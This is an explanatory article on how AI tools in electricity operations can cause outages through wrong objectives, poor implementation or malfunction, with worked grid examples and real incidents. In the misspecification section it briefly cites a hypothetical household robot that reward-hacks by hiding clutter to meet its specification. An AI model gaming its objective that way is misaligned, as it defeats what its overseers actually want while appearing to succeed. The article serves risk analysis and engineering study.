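# AI Failures in Electricity Operations: Wrong Objectives, Poor Implementation and Malfunction

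## What AI does in electricity operations

Artificial intelligence (AI) in electricity operations is the use of machine-learning models and related software to forecast demand, look for faults, schedule batteries and advise the people who run power networks. US law defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans define. This includes both a regression that predicts tomorrow's demand and a language model that answers an engineer's questions. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to electric utilities.

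An AI system used in electricity operations can interrupt supply without anyone attacking it. Its designers may give it an objective that leaves out something the operator needs. It may predict wrongly, someone may connect it to the wrong data, or it may crash. "Operator" here means the organisation, or the person in its control room, responsible for running part of the electricity system. An operator wants safety first, then reliable supply, then low cost, and never writes down all the limits these priorities imply. There are few publicly documented outages caused by AI systems, so most of the evidence comes from simulations, benchmarks and investigations of conventional automation.

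### Balance, limits and contingencies

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy. Generation has to match consumption, plus losses, from second to second, and the frequency of the alternating current shows whether it does. The normal value is 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. When consumption exceeds generation, the shortfall comes out of the kinetic energy of the spinning generators, which slow down, and the frequency falls with them. The initial rate of fall is

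df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the missing power, S the total rating of the running machines, and H the number of seconds for which their stored energy could supply that rating. Suppose machines rated at 50,000 megawatts (MW) are running with H at 4 seconds, and a 1,000 MW power station drops out. Frequency starts to fall at 0.15 Hz per second. With no response at all it would pass 59.3 Hz, the level at which Texas begins automatic load shedding, in under five seconds. Load shedding is the deliberate disconnection of customers to save the rest of the network.

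No person can act in that time, so the first responses are automatic. Generators and batteries adjust their output within seconds as the frequency changes. A slower central control then brings the frequency back to normal. About every five minutes, a dispatch program works out the cheapest set of generator outputs that stays within the network's limits. Some power stations take hours to start, so operators also need forecasts to plan further ahead.

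Frequency is nearly the same across a whole interconnected grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Operators hold it within a band at each point by switching equipment and adjusting transformers and generators. When voltage is low, equipment can draw more current to compensate, which lowers the voltage further and can lead to collapse. High voltage damages insulation and can make generators disconnect. Lines also have heat limits, because conductors sag towards trees as they get hotter.

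The network must keep within these limits and also be able to survive a contingency, the sudden loss of a line, generator or other element. Suppose two identical parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW. If they carry 2,000 MW between them and one disconnects, its flow shifts to the other at once, because physics alone determines how current divides among the available paths. The remaining line then carries twice its limit. The operator therefore holds the pair to 1,000 MW in total and accepts the cost of the unused capacity. Engineers call this the N-1 rule. Ignoring it risks a cascade, in which each disconnection overloads or disturbs other equipment until that disconnects too. Automatic devices called protection do much of the disconnecting, cutting equipment off when measurements pass set limits. After a contingency, the operator has to rearrange the system to withstand the next one. North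 American standards allow at most 30 minutes to get back within the limits whose breach is most likely to lead to a cascade.

### What the control room's software does

Devices in substations measure voltages, currents and switch positions and send the readings to a front-end processor in the control room every few seconds. The supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects these readings and carries commands back. Phasor measurement units are faster sensors that take time-stamped readings many times a second, which a concentrator aligns by time. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), shows these components alongside the link through which control centres exchange data and the simulator on which dispatchers train.

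Raw readings contain errors and gaps. A program known as the state estimator therefore looks for the set of voltages, x, that best fits all of them together, by minimising

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what that instrument should show if x were true, and σᵢ is its usual error, so more precise instruments count for more. The function h comes from a model of the network. If that model shows a switch as closed when it is open, the estimate can be wrong even if every sensor is working. Contingency analysis starts from the estimate, removes one element at a time, recalculates the flows and lists the losses that would violate a limit. The operator uses the list to decide what to adjust.

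CIGRÉ, the international association of power-system engineers, set up a working group in 2022 on machine learning in network operation. The group named data overload, operators' mental load and excessive manual work among the problems AI might ease.

### The tasks, and how far each has got

Forecasting is the best-documented use. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's load. Its review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools that its engineers have built and added to an internal analysis platform. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, individually and in total. The other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are sites that can cut their demand at short notice. Every hour, both tools produce new forecasts for the next two hours in five-minute steps, and for the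 next day and week in hourly steps. Seven machine-learning models produce separate forecasts, which the tool averages, and a different type of neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Averaging reduces the effect of any one model's errors. It helps less in situations missing from all seven models' training data, which is presumably one reason for the extra network.

Anomaly detection means learning what normal data look like and flagging departures. ERCOT's staff traced most anomalies in market prices to wrong input data in the five-minute dispatch program, and the existing rule-based checks could miss some problems for more than six months. A machine-learning replacement examines the inputs and prices together. ERCOT at one point lists this among techniques it has already deployed, but its detailed account describes the tool as still in development, with promising early results.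 Utilities also use anomaly detection on physical equipment. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, says in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* that it uses AI to find potential equipment problems before they affect customers.

When a tree falls on a power line, protective equipment disconnects the line, and crews then have to find the fault. A fault-location model estimates its position from currents and voltages recorded just before the disconnection and from sensors along the line. The estimate helps crews arrive sooner and allows switches to isolate a shorter section. Stewart and colleagues, at Idaho National Laboratory, write that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, but they cite only an article by a software company, which is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

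Contingency screening reduces the number of possible equipment losses that need a full calculation. A network of 10,000 elements has 10,000 single losses to check but almost 50 million pairs, far too many to calculate in full every few minutes. A trained model can estimate which cases are dangerous and pass on only those for full calculation. This saves computing time, but a dangerous case that the model ranks low is never fully calculated. *Knowledge Sharing Brief AI in Power Systems* (2024), from ISON, an international network of system operators, listed rapid contingency analysis as a potential research area. A year later, ERCOT still said that machine learning "may help" speed up security studies, and explained that computing time forces it to limit the scope of its real-time studies.

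A battery scheduler sets when a battery charges and discharges, based on current and expected prices, wear on the cells, and any reserve the owner has promised to the grid. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, suits this problem in theory, and ERCOT lists battery optimisation among its possible uses. ERCOT has built a forecast of the batteries' charge but does not use it to control them.

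Language-model assistants are the newest AI tools in electricity operations and, so far, are mostly used outside the control room. Dairyland Power Cooperative launched a private platform called VoltWrite in March 2025 and offers it to other rural cooperatives. Stewart and colleagues give an example in which field inspectors use it through augmented-reality glasses. The system operators in ISON described custom assistants for company policies and desk procedures. ERCOT sees further possible uses, including recommendations on load shedding in an emergency. Yet the same review warns that language models lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to physical principles. It adds that they are less reliable in critical uses because their answers are probabilistic and they can process only a limited amount of text at once. A wrong answer matters far more when an assistant proposes which neighbourhoods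 to disconnect than when it looks up a procedure, though both may run on the same model.

Security rules also shape what operators can install. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability rules for the continent's main grids. The NLR slides say that NERC's critical-infrastructure standards currently allow no cloud service, and they propose a model small enough to run on a laptop. ERCOT is more cautious, saying that the standards' definitions may need revision before cloud computing can properly accommodate critical grid systems. Many smaller utilities fall under lighter regulation and, according to Stewart and colleagues, have moved to the cloud quickly. They also have less money for testing and less power to make a supplier change its product.

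### Three levels of authority

A 2024 NERC white paper distinguishes three levels of authority for AI in real-time operations. In decision support, the AI advises and a person decides. As a co-pilot, it works alongside the operator throughout a task. In active control, its output changes equipment settings, with or without a person's approval.

If a power line is heading for an overload, a decision-support tool might rank three ways to relieve it. A co-pilot might also draft the switching steps for the chosen option and check each one with the operator. Under active control, the software sends the command directly to the switch, perhaps after someone has clicked "approve". How well that approval works as a safeguard depends on how well people supervise software that is usually right.

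The labels describe who issues the command, but a system can have much more influence than its label suggests. A demand forecast is advice when an engineer reads it on a screen. When the same forecast goes automatically into the dispatch program, it changes power stations' output every five minutes, even though the forecasting model has been given no control over them. The pricing errors that ERCOT traced to bad dispatch inputs arose in this way.

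NERC's white paper also reported a 2024 industry survey, but it had only 47 respondents, so one changed answer would move a percentage by about two points. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* reports a larger survey from the same year, of about 110 experts: 52% from system operators and utilities, 22% from vendors and 26% from academia. Of these, 63% thought machine learning was important for operating the power system, above all for improving human decisions and for forecasting demand and renewable output. Half reported scattered interest across departments, with isolated prototypes and no common plan. Everyone in the sample used or developed machine learning for the grid, so 63% is fairly low, and the industry as a whole was probably less convinced.

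### Autonomous control in late 2026

In April 2024, the US Department of Energy (DOE) judged that autonomous AI control of critical systems was unlikely in the near term. Two and a half years later, that judgement still holds for transmission control rooms, as far as public accounts show. The AI tools in use at ERCOT, for example, provide information to its staff. Among the more ambitious uses of AI agents, software that carries out several steps of a task by itself, is one in planning at Duke Energy. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that the agents prepare data for studies of new grid connections. Amazon Web Services, which sells the program, says it cuts about two weeks of manual work to hours. Conventional simulation software still does the modelling, and Duke's engineers make the final decisions.

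Federal funding is moving towards operations, though. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the Genesis Mission, a DOE research programme, funds AI tools to manage the grid and support operators in real time. DOE aims to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster. A decision that takes ten minutes today would then take six to thirty seconds, which leaves a person little time to disagree. For now this is research. The programme's project at Brookhaven Lab, which is meant to help plan for new loads, has three years to develop a model that could simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours.

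The 2024 judgement seems weaker at the edges of the grid. A battery that follows five-minute prices needs new instructions throughout the day, and its owner's software normally sends them without human approval. On many local networks, automatic switches isolate a damaged section and restore supply to the rest before a dispatcher can respond. Neither arrangement requires machine learning, and much of this automation follows fixed rules. But a supplier can add a learned forecast or fault classifier to such a product without adding a human approval step, and the model then has active control, however the product is marketed. Stewart and colleagues note that AI can enter a utility inside the devices it installs, as well as through systems it builds or buys. They argue that high-consequence actions such as autonomous protection may need a fallback and manual operation, and they note that no widespread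 regulation covers AI in the sector.

Even regulators lack a clear count of how many such products are running. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, has started an initiative called SAFERai.power to help utilities judge whether an AI application is ready for operational use. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the initiative's framework will cover failure modes and levels of autonomy, and its more than 25 founding members include NERC. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose the policies that govern it, Utility Dive reported. The commission's concerns include misconfiguration errors and "functional brittleness". The utilities have 60 days to answer, until mid-November.

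## How a wrong output becomes an outage

A wrong forecast or recommendation interrupts supply only if it changes what equipment does, or keeps a person from changing it, and then gets past several safeguards. A demand forecast that is too low can leave too little reserve. A switching or dispatch action can overload a line, and wrong voltage control can make generators disconnect. A missed alarm can leave operators unaware of any of these problems. The best-recorded recent examples involve conventional equipment rather than AI, but an AI error would affect the grid in the same physical ways.

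### A low forecast and too little reserve

Suppose an operator expects demand of 100,000 MW tomorrow afternoon and schedules 103,000 MW of generation, which leaves 3,000 MW in reserve. Demand then reaches 102,500 MW, a smaller forecast error than some during past winter storms. The reserve shrinks to 500 MW, but nobody loses supply. If a 1,000 MW power station then fails, the reserve covers half the loss, and the operator has to cut supply to customers by the other 500 MW.

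The operator has several chances to break this chain. The day before, staff can compare forecasts from different models and schedule extra generation if the forecasts disagree. As the afternoon approaches, newer forecasts replace the old one, and the operator can start fast gas turbines or buy power from neighbouring grids. It can then call on customers who have agreed to use less electricity in return for payment. As a last step, it can order load shedding district by district, which is still an outage, but the operator chooses its size.

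PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in Virginia and other Mid-Atlantic states, used some of these safeguards during the heat of early July 2026. It issued an emergency alert on 30 June to prepare for the following day (PJM, 2026). Demand peaked at a record 168,158 MW on 2 July, according to preliminary data from ReliabilityFirst, the regional reliability body. PJM's seasonal forecast for an extreme summer, which had a one-in-ten chance of being too low, was 169,126 MW, so its long-range planning had allowed for a peak this high.

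The forecasts for that afternoon seem to have done worse. Industry blogger kilovar1959 (2026) writes in *The Record We Won't Know for Sixty Days* that demand was still climbing at 5:01 pm, when every forecast curve showed it falling, and that the wholesale price had reached $1,139 per megawatt-hour. This is one practitioner's early account, and official reviews take months. PJM (2026) called on its paid volunteers that day to cut demand by an expected 6,113 MW, and operators did not cut power to any other customers.

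Those volunteers need notice of 30 minutes, one hour or two hours, depending on their contracts, so they cannot respond in time to a forecast error that becomes visible only 20 minutes ahead. Overestimating demand is far less dangerous. PJM (2026) noted that wildfire smoke lowered temperatures and demand in its area that same month. A forecast that misses such an effect is too high, and the operator pays for power stations it does not need.

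### How fast frequency falls

Once the reserve runs out, the kinetic energy of the spinning generators covers any further shortfall, and frequency starts to fall at f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S). The formula includes a 2 because kinetic energy varies with the square of speed, so a 1% drop in frequency releases about 2% of that energy.

For example, a grid might have a normal frequency f₀ of 50 Hz and running machines whose total rating S is 30,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit similar to the megawatt that also counts current delivering no net energy. The machines' stored energy could supply that rating for H = 4 seconds. If a power station fails and the grid loses ΔP = 1,000 MW, frequency falls at 50 × 1,000 / (2 × 4 × 30,000), or about 0.21 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it reaches 49 Hz in about 4.8 seconds, and automatic load shedding begins at that frequency in continental Europe.

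Readings reach the control room every few seconds, so an operator might see one or two new values in that time. Nobody could find the cause, choose a remedy and carry it out that quickly. If solar panels and wind turbines had displaced half of the spinning machines, S would be 15,000 MVA and the same fall would take 2.4 seconds. The automatic response of generators and batteries slows the fall if the operator has kept some of their capacity free. People can therefore correct a bad forecast in the hours before a power station fails and rebuild the reserve in the minutes afterwards, but they depend on automatic equipment in between.

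### An action that overloads a line

Overloads usually allow more time, because conductors take minutes to heat up, but they can be harder to foresee. Suppose three identical parallel lines each carry 600 MW and have a limit of 1,000 MW. An AI tool recommends opening one of them to relieve a transformer elsewhere. The other two then carry 900 MW each, and every reading on the operator's screen is within its limit. But the network can no longer withstand the loss of another line. If a second line disconnects, the third has to carry all 1,800 MW. Heating grows with the square of the current, so that line produces 3.24 times as much heat as it does at its limit.

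Contingency analysis should catch the mistake before anyone opens the switch, if someone runs it on the proposed arrangement as well as the present one. It will miss the danger if its network model is out of date, or if a learned screening model has ranked this case too low for a full calculation. Human approval adds little when the person looks only at present flows, which are within limits. The interlocks on the switch don't help much either, since they check whether it can open safely but not how opening it affects the lines around it. A safety filter, a separate check that blocks actions breaking a stated limit, would stop the switching only if its limits covered the loss of a second line.

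If the switch opens anyway, the next run of contingency analysis can still detect the problem, and the operator can close the line again. After a second line has disconnected, the operator has to reduce generation at one end and raise it at the other before the last line overheats. If that takes too long, the line sags into a tree or its protection disconnects it. The 1,800 MW then moves to other routes, which may be weaker. Each further disconnection leaves even less time to respond, and by then only automatic schemes that cut generation, shed load or split the network are fast enough to stop the cascade.

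A dispatch error can also lead to an outage, but in smaller steps. If a model estimates that a line can carry 1,200 MW when its real limit is 1,000 MW, the dispatch program will use the extra 200 MW whenever that is cheaper. An operator may notice and adjust the generators by hand, but the program may reverse the change five minutes later. The slower progression gives people more chances to notice the pattern, but it will continue until they correct the estimated limit.

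### Voltage control that makes generators disconnect

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, energy that alternating current moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without delivering it to anyone. Producing reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Power lines produce it when lightly loaded and absorb it when heavily loaded. Operators balance production and absorption with generators, capacitors that produce reactive power, and coils called shunt reactors that absorb it.

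A faulty controller that connects too few reactors lets the voltage rise. Generators with voltage regulators normally counter this by absorbing more reactive power. The highest voltage the operator permits should also be far enough below the voltage at which protection disconnects generators to give staff time to act. If the voltage reaches that disconnection level, the first generators disconnect and stop absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage further and pushes the next generators towards their own limits.

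Spain and Portugal lost power in this way on 28 April 2025, in the most severe European blackout in over 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) identifies several interacting causes rather than a single root cause, and they do not include a failure of AI control.

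That morning, power had begun to oscillate across the grid. Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations with an agreed procedure that reduced the flow on some lines. Lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power, so the voltage rose, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors when the voltage dropped during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and because Spanish staff switch the reactors by hand, there was no time to connect the rest.

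Other safeguards were weak too. Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. For example, a plant that absorbs 10 units while generating 100 MW absorbs only 5 when its output drops to 50 MW, even if the voltage is rising. Some conventional generators did not supply the required voltage support, and the rules set no response time for it. Power Magazine reported that Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, which left almost none of the usual safety margin.

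At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada. Another 727 MW followed in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the loss in Granada, all the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic load shedding operated but could not stop the collapse. It is designed to correct a shortage of generation, and disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

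Investigators found that protection at some generators disconnected them at voltages they should have withstood. But according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, the panel could not establish what caused most of the early disconnections, so wrong settings explain only part of the event. An automatic controller that reconnected the reactors within seconds might have held the voltage down, but a faulty one could have disconnected them just as fast.

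### A missed or hidden alarm

A missed alarm does harm indirectly, by taking away the operator's chance to interrupt one of the other chains of events. Suppose a storm sets off 2,000 alarms in an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds. Nobody can read them all, so a learned filter groups related alarms and shows the operator 100. If the filter hides the alarm for a disconnected line, the operator still believes the network can survive another loss and does nothing. The next disconnection then starts a cascade.

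Several checks would normally reveal the first loss. The state estimator should show that the flows no longer match its model, and a neighbouring operator may see the same line go out and call. A watchdog program can raise its own alarm when the main alarm system goes quiet. That protection mattered in the 2003 North American blackout, when alarm software stopped without warning. These checks help only if they do not depend on the same data and software as the filter.

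Some dangerous conditions have no alarm. pv magazine reported that, before the Iberian blackout, operators had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying. A correct alarm can also come too late. On 22 July 2026, abnormal-voltage alarms reached Dominion Energy, the utility in northern Virginia, at 07:56:15. Eighteen seconds later, 2,970 MW of demand dropped off its network.

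### Many devices acting at once

The demand that disconnected came from data centres. A conductor on a 230 kV line had pulled free of its sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the joint overheat. Each time the fault recurred, the line's protection cut the line off within two or three cycles of the alternating current, about 0.03 to 0.05 seconds. Power equipment at the data centres detected the disturbances and switched the sites to their own backup supplies. With that load gone, the voltage rose, and a further 1,099 MW disconnected just over a minute after the first group. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports this sequence in its preliminary findings and puts the total loss at about 3,800 MW, although the two losses add up to more.

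Demand across PJM fell by 3.8%, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Frequency rose only to 60.092 Hz because PJM shares its frequency with most of eastern North America. On the 30,000 MVA grid in the earlier calculation, losing 3,800 MW of demand would have raised frequency by about 0.8 Hz per second. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. It was still the largest event of its kind in PJM's history, exceeding losses of about 1,500 MW in July 2024 and February 2025. Many of these sites may run AI models, but ordinary electrical protection disconnected them.

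Grid planning copes well with independent failures. If 100 data centres of 30 MW each have an independent 1% chance of disconnecting during a given disturbance, the average loss is 30 MW, and fewer than one disturbance in a thousand disconnects six or more sites. If all 100 instead disconnect at the same threshold, and a disturbance has a 1% chance of crossing it, the average loss is still 30 MW, but one disturbance in a hundred disconnects all 3,000 MW. Tests of a single site would show the same 1% chance of disconnection in both cases.

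In the 2024 event, a faulty line switched itself back on repeatedly, as lines do in case a fault has cleared, and caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many data centres had controls with the same rule, which moved them to backup power after three dips in a minute and kept them there until someone reconnected them by hand. NERC (2025) called the rule "3 strikes you're out", and NERC's *Incident Review* found that all the lost load was data centres. *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine commentary by Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, reports that most of the lasting loss, about 1,260 MW, came at the third dip. The timing in 2026 looks similar, as Dominion's log shows a line tripping at least four times in the 24 seconds before the first big loss. But the preliminary findings attribute the loss to sensitivity to voltage in general and do not identify a counting rule.

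Engineers disagree about what was wrong. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said the data centres were too sensitive and disconnected too early. If he is right, they need wider tolerances. Savalia argues that no individual setting was wrong, but that companies had copied the same designs from site to site and nobody had coordinated them with the grid's practice of switching lines back on. Fixing that would also require utilities and data centres to share their settings, and Savalia works for a company that would bear part of the cost. The timeline supports him in one respect, since each building successfully protected its own computers and the danger came from the number of buildings involved.

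PJM is considering rules that would require large sites to stay connected through brief disturbances (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). NERC has until 31 December 2026 to file its first reliability standards for such loads, but minimum requirements for staying connected are not due until 2027.

AI could create the same kind of dependence among devices that now behave differently. A thousand batteries that use one supplier's price forecast may all start charging in the same five minutes, so an error in that forecast would affect all of them at once. Random delays or a limit on how quickly the whole fleet can change its output would spread out the response. A larger reserve would also cover the error, but whoever sets its size has to know that the batteries share a forecast.

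### RAND's simulations

Operators that use similar AI tools might also disturb the grid without sharing a single setting. RAND, a US research organisation, explored this in a working paper that has not been through formal peer review. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an existing model in which generating companies choose how much power to produce and "aggregators" choose how much demand to serve. The model scores the whole system as

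welfare = benefits to consumers − cost of generation − λ × |demand + losses − generation|

where λ is a large penalty on any mismatch between supply and demand. At each step the simulation cuts some players off from communications and picks one player at random to make a new choice. If that player still has a connection, it selects option a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(a′))

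Here u(a) is the player's own payoff from option a, given what the others are doing, and a higher T makes the best option more likely. The sum covers all the options the player can consider. Players with AI consider every possible level of output or demand, while the rest consider only levels close to their current one. Both are unlikely to choose badly, but a player with AI can make a much larger mistake.

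The researchers gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve players of each type, and in two further cases to six players of one type only. They ran each case 50 times for 1,000 steps. With one AI user of each type, welfare rose slowly towards its maximum, and with three it got there quickly and mostly stayed. With six or more it rose even faster, but more and more runs then dropped to a much worse state, scoring around −4.5 million, compared with roughly −16,000 for the runs with three. A big mistake by one player was hard to undo, because the next player might be of the wrong type or lack the room to compensate. Runs without AI that reached the bad state never recovered either.

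Tapia and colleagues also tested AI that decided faster, had more reliable communications or picked the best option more often, but none of these changes produced the drop. Limiting AI users to small steps prevented the worst outcome, but the runs stabilized at about −970,000, well short of the best results. They recommend such limits, along with human oversight and keeping AI to less critical positions.

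These results are weak evidence about real grids. Nothing in the model learns or forecasts, so "AI" only means a wider choice of actions. The original model already gave every player that full choice, and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce its published results. Their version fell into the bad state even before they added AI, so the drop could come from their implementation. The welfare score has no direct physical meaning, and the model contains no overloaded lines or cascades. RAND's summary for general readers describes "thousands of simulations of a working power grid", but the cases in the paper come to about 1,400 runs of an abstract game. A more convincing test would put the same decision rules into a network model with line limits and protection, where a large, badly timed change in output could cause a disconnection.

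## Telling misspecification from malfunction

A battery that discharges at the wrong moment leaves the same gap in supply whether someone gave its software the wrong goal or the software froze. These faults need very different repairs, so investigators have to find out where the error arose.

### Four steps where an error can enter

An operator's goals pass through four steps before they affect any equipment. First, someone writes them down as a specification, meaning the objective, constraints and requirements that the AI system receives. Developers then train a model to meet that specification. Next, engineers install the model and connect it to live data and other software. Finally, the installed system runs day to day.

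A misspecification occurs when someone writes down goals that do not express what the operator wants. A system can then meet its specification fully and still do harm. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose designers want a tidy house but reward it for reducing visible clutter. The robot might exploit this loophole by hiding things in the wrong cabinets, which researchers call reward hacking.

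A learned-model error arises in training. The specification is right and the software runs as built, but the model predicts or decides wrongly. People introduce an implementation fault when they connect, configure, update or use the system incorrectly, for example with a wrong unit or an outdated network model. A malfunction occurs while the system is running and stops it from running as its engineers built and configured it, for example when the system crashes, a process freezes or a sensor fails.

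*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes its definitions from an international software standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765:2017, which defines a failure as the loss of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform within specified limits. A battery scheduler that follows a badly chosen objective performs within its specified limits, so on a narrow reading it has not failed. An incident log based on that definition could leave out misspecifications entirely.

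DOE's April 2024 assessment sorted unintentional AI failures into bias, extrapolation and misalignment. Bias is a systematic skew in a model's outputs, extrapolation is use outside the conditions in the training data, and misalignment is behaviour that departs from what people intended. These classes describe how a system goes wrong, but they don't always show which step needs repair. A demand forecast that is always 2% too low is biased, but the bias could have several causes. If the training data leave out recently built data centres, it is a learned-model error. If the accuracy score penalises high forecasts more than low ones, it is a misspecification. If the data feed omits one district's meters, it is an implementation fault.

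Extrapolation usually produces learned-model errors, but installing a model in a region its supplier never approved it for is also an implementation fault. Misalignment spans the first two steps because it covers both objectives that people wrote wrongly and objectives that a model learned wrongly. A frozen process or a wrong unit fits none of the three classes, presumably because ordinary software has those problems too. The department's list is still useful to testers, who can see from "extrapolation" that they should try unusual weather but can't tell from "learned-model error" where to look.

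### One wrong sale, four possible causes

Suppose a battery holds 100 megawatt-hours (MWh). Selling the energy now earns $250 per MWh more than selling it later, or $25,000 in all. There is also a 5% chance of an emergency in which the stored energy would prevent 100 MWh of lost supply, and the battery could not recharge in time. The operator values lost supply at $10,000 per MWh, a figure known as the value of lost load. The scheduler should sell only if

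g > p × V

where g is the extra income per MWh from selling now, p the probability of an emergency, and V the value of lost load. Here g is $250 and p × V is $500. For the whole battery, a gain of $25,000 stands against an expected loss of $50,000, so the battery should hold its energy. Any one of four faults would make it sell.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Gain the software calculates | Expected loss it calculates |
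|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, so the battery holds | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Misspecification | Designers set the penalty for lost supply at $1,000 per MWh | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Learned-model error | The model estimates the probability at 1% | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Implementation fault | The price feed shows a difference of $2,500 per MWh | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Malfunction | A frozen process repeats an old command to sell | No new calculation | No new calculation |

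Results alone are a poor guide to whether anything is wrong. No emergency follows 19 out of 20 sales, and each of those leaves the owner $25,000 better off. The chance that 13 such sales in a row turn out well is about 51%. An owner who judged the scheduler by its income would probably be pleased with it for quite a while, even though each sale loses an average of $25,000.

The commands do not reveal the cause either. With correct values and a price difference of $250, the scheduler sells only when the probability of an emergency is below 2.5%. A penalty of $1,000 raises that threshold to 25%. So does a price feed that always reads ten times too high, because multiplying g by ten has the same effect on the comparison as dividing V by ten. Two batteries with these faults would issue identical commands at every price and every level of risk, so someone has to look inside the system to tell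 them apart.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software agents, classifying a fault's type, visible symptom and root cause separately. In a survey of 145 developers, 83.8% said the scheme covered the faults they had met. They work on AI agents in general, so their answers only indirectly support using such a scheme in a control room.

### Working back from the command

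Investigators can start from the wrong command and work back towards the operator's goals, correcting one step at a time. They need a record of the inputs, the software version, the settings and the commands.

Investigators begin by replaying the recorded inputs through a clean copy of the same software with the same settings. If the copy holds the energy, the original system malfunctioned, because it did not do what its software does with those inputs. If the copy also sells, the software ran as built. They then correct the inputs and settings, for example by taking prices from the market's published record. If the copy now holds the energy, the wrong price caused the sale, and they have to trace where it arose. It is an implementation fault if someone entered the wrong unit, and a malfunction if a price server began sending corrupted values.

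If the copy still sells with correct inputs, investigators compare the model's estimate with what the specification asked for. Replacing 1% with 5% makes the battery hold its charge, which points to a learned-model error. Confirming that 5% was right is difficult because nobody can observe a probability directly, and a single quiet day is consistent with both figures. Investigators need many days on which the model forecast 1%. If the real risk on those days was 5%, 100 of them would bring at most one emergency only about 4% of the time. So 100 days would usually expose the error, but conditions like these may be rare enough that collecting them takes years.

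If the battery sells even with correct inputs and a correct probability, it is following its specification. The investigators then compare the specification with the operator's goals and find a value of $1,000 where the operator would have wanted $10,000. Engineers can run this last test before installing anything, because it needs no log. They assume the system will do exactly what the specification requires and ask whether that could still hurt someone or interrupt supply.

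Replay does not reliably reproduce every failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which links the causes of AI failures to signals engineers can observe, lists timeouts and nondeterminism among the failures of tools and interfaces. A timeout may appear only when the control room's computers are busy, so a replay on an idle test machine would not show it. A nondeterministic language model may recommend selling in three replays out of ten, so a single replay would prove very little. Investigators would have to run the replay many times and compare how often each answer appears.

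Two faults in a system can also hide each other. Suppose the penalty is $1,000 and the model puts the probability at 50%. Then p × V is $500, which is the correct figure, and the battery holds. An engineer later improves the model so that it estimates 5%, p × V drops to $50, and the battery starts to sell. The improvement looks like the cause, and reversing it would seem to fix the problem. After any repair, engineers should test the whole chain again, not just the part they changed.

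### When several systems fail in the same way

Another way to look for a misspecification is to give the same task to several independent systems. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested three AI agents on the same 41 kinds of power-engineering task, such as calculating short-circuit currents or scheduling generators. A program recalculated the engineering quantities behind each answer and checked whether the answer respected the limits.

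Trashchenkov took failures that differed between agents as evidence about their abilities, but first suspected the task when all the agents failed in the same way. Several tasks had unstated conventions, misleading field descriptions or checks that rejected acceptable answers. He confirmed each defect by correcting the task and watching the same agents succeed, which is strong evidence because only the specification had changed.

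One task was to find the damaged section of a power line from sensor readings and customer complaints. All three agents chose the same section, but the grading program rejected it because of an off-by-one error in its model of the sensors. The section it accepted instead contradicted the sensor readings. The benchmark's reference solution could not reveal the error because it used the same function as the grader.

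Agreement among systems is only a reason to investigate, though. All three agents also failed one storage-scheduling task in the same way, even though the task was sound. Trashchenkov notes that the method gets weaker as tasks get harder, because agents make more genuine errors and more of those errors coincide. The test cases were also small textbook examples, and each agent attempted each one only once.

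The benchmark also separates malfunctions from wrong answers. It lets an agent retry after a dropped connection or a service outage, but not after a poor answer, because repeated attempts would inflate the score. An operator who reruns an AI tool until its advice looks reasonable, and records the earlier answers as malfunctions, would similarly hide errors in the learned model.

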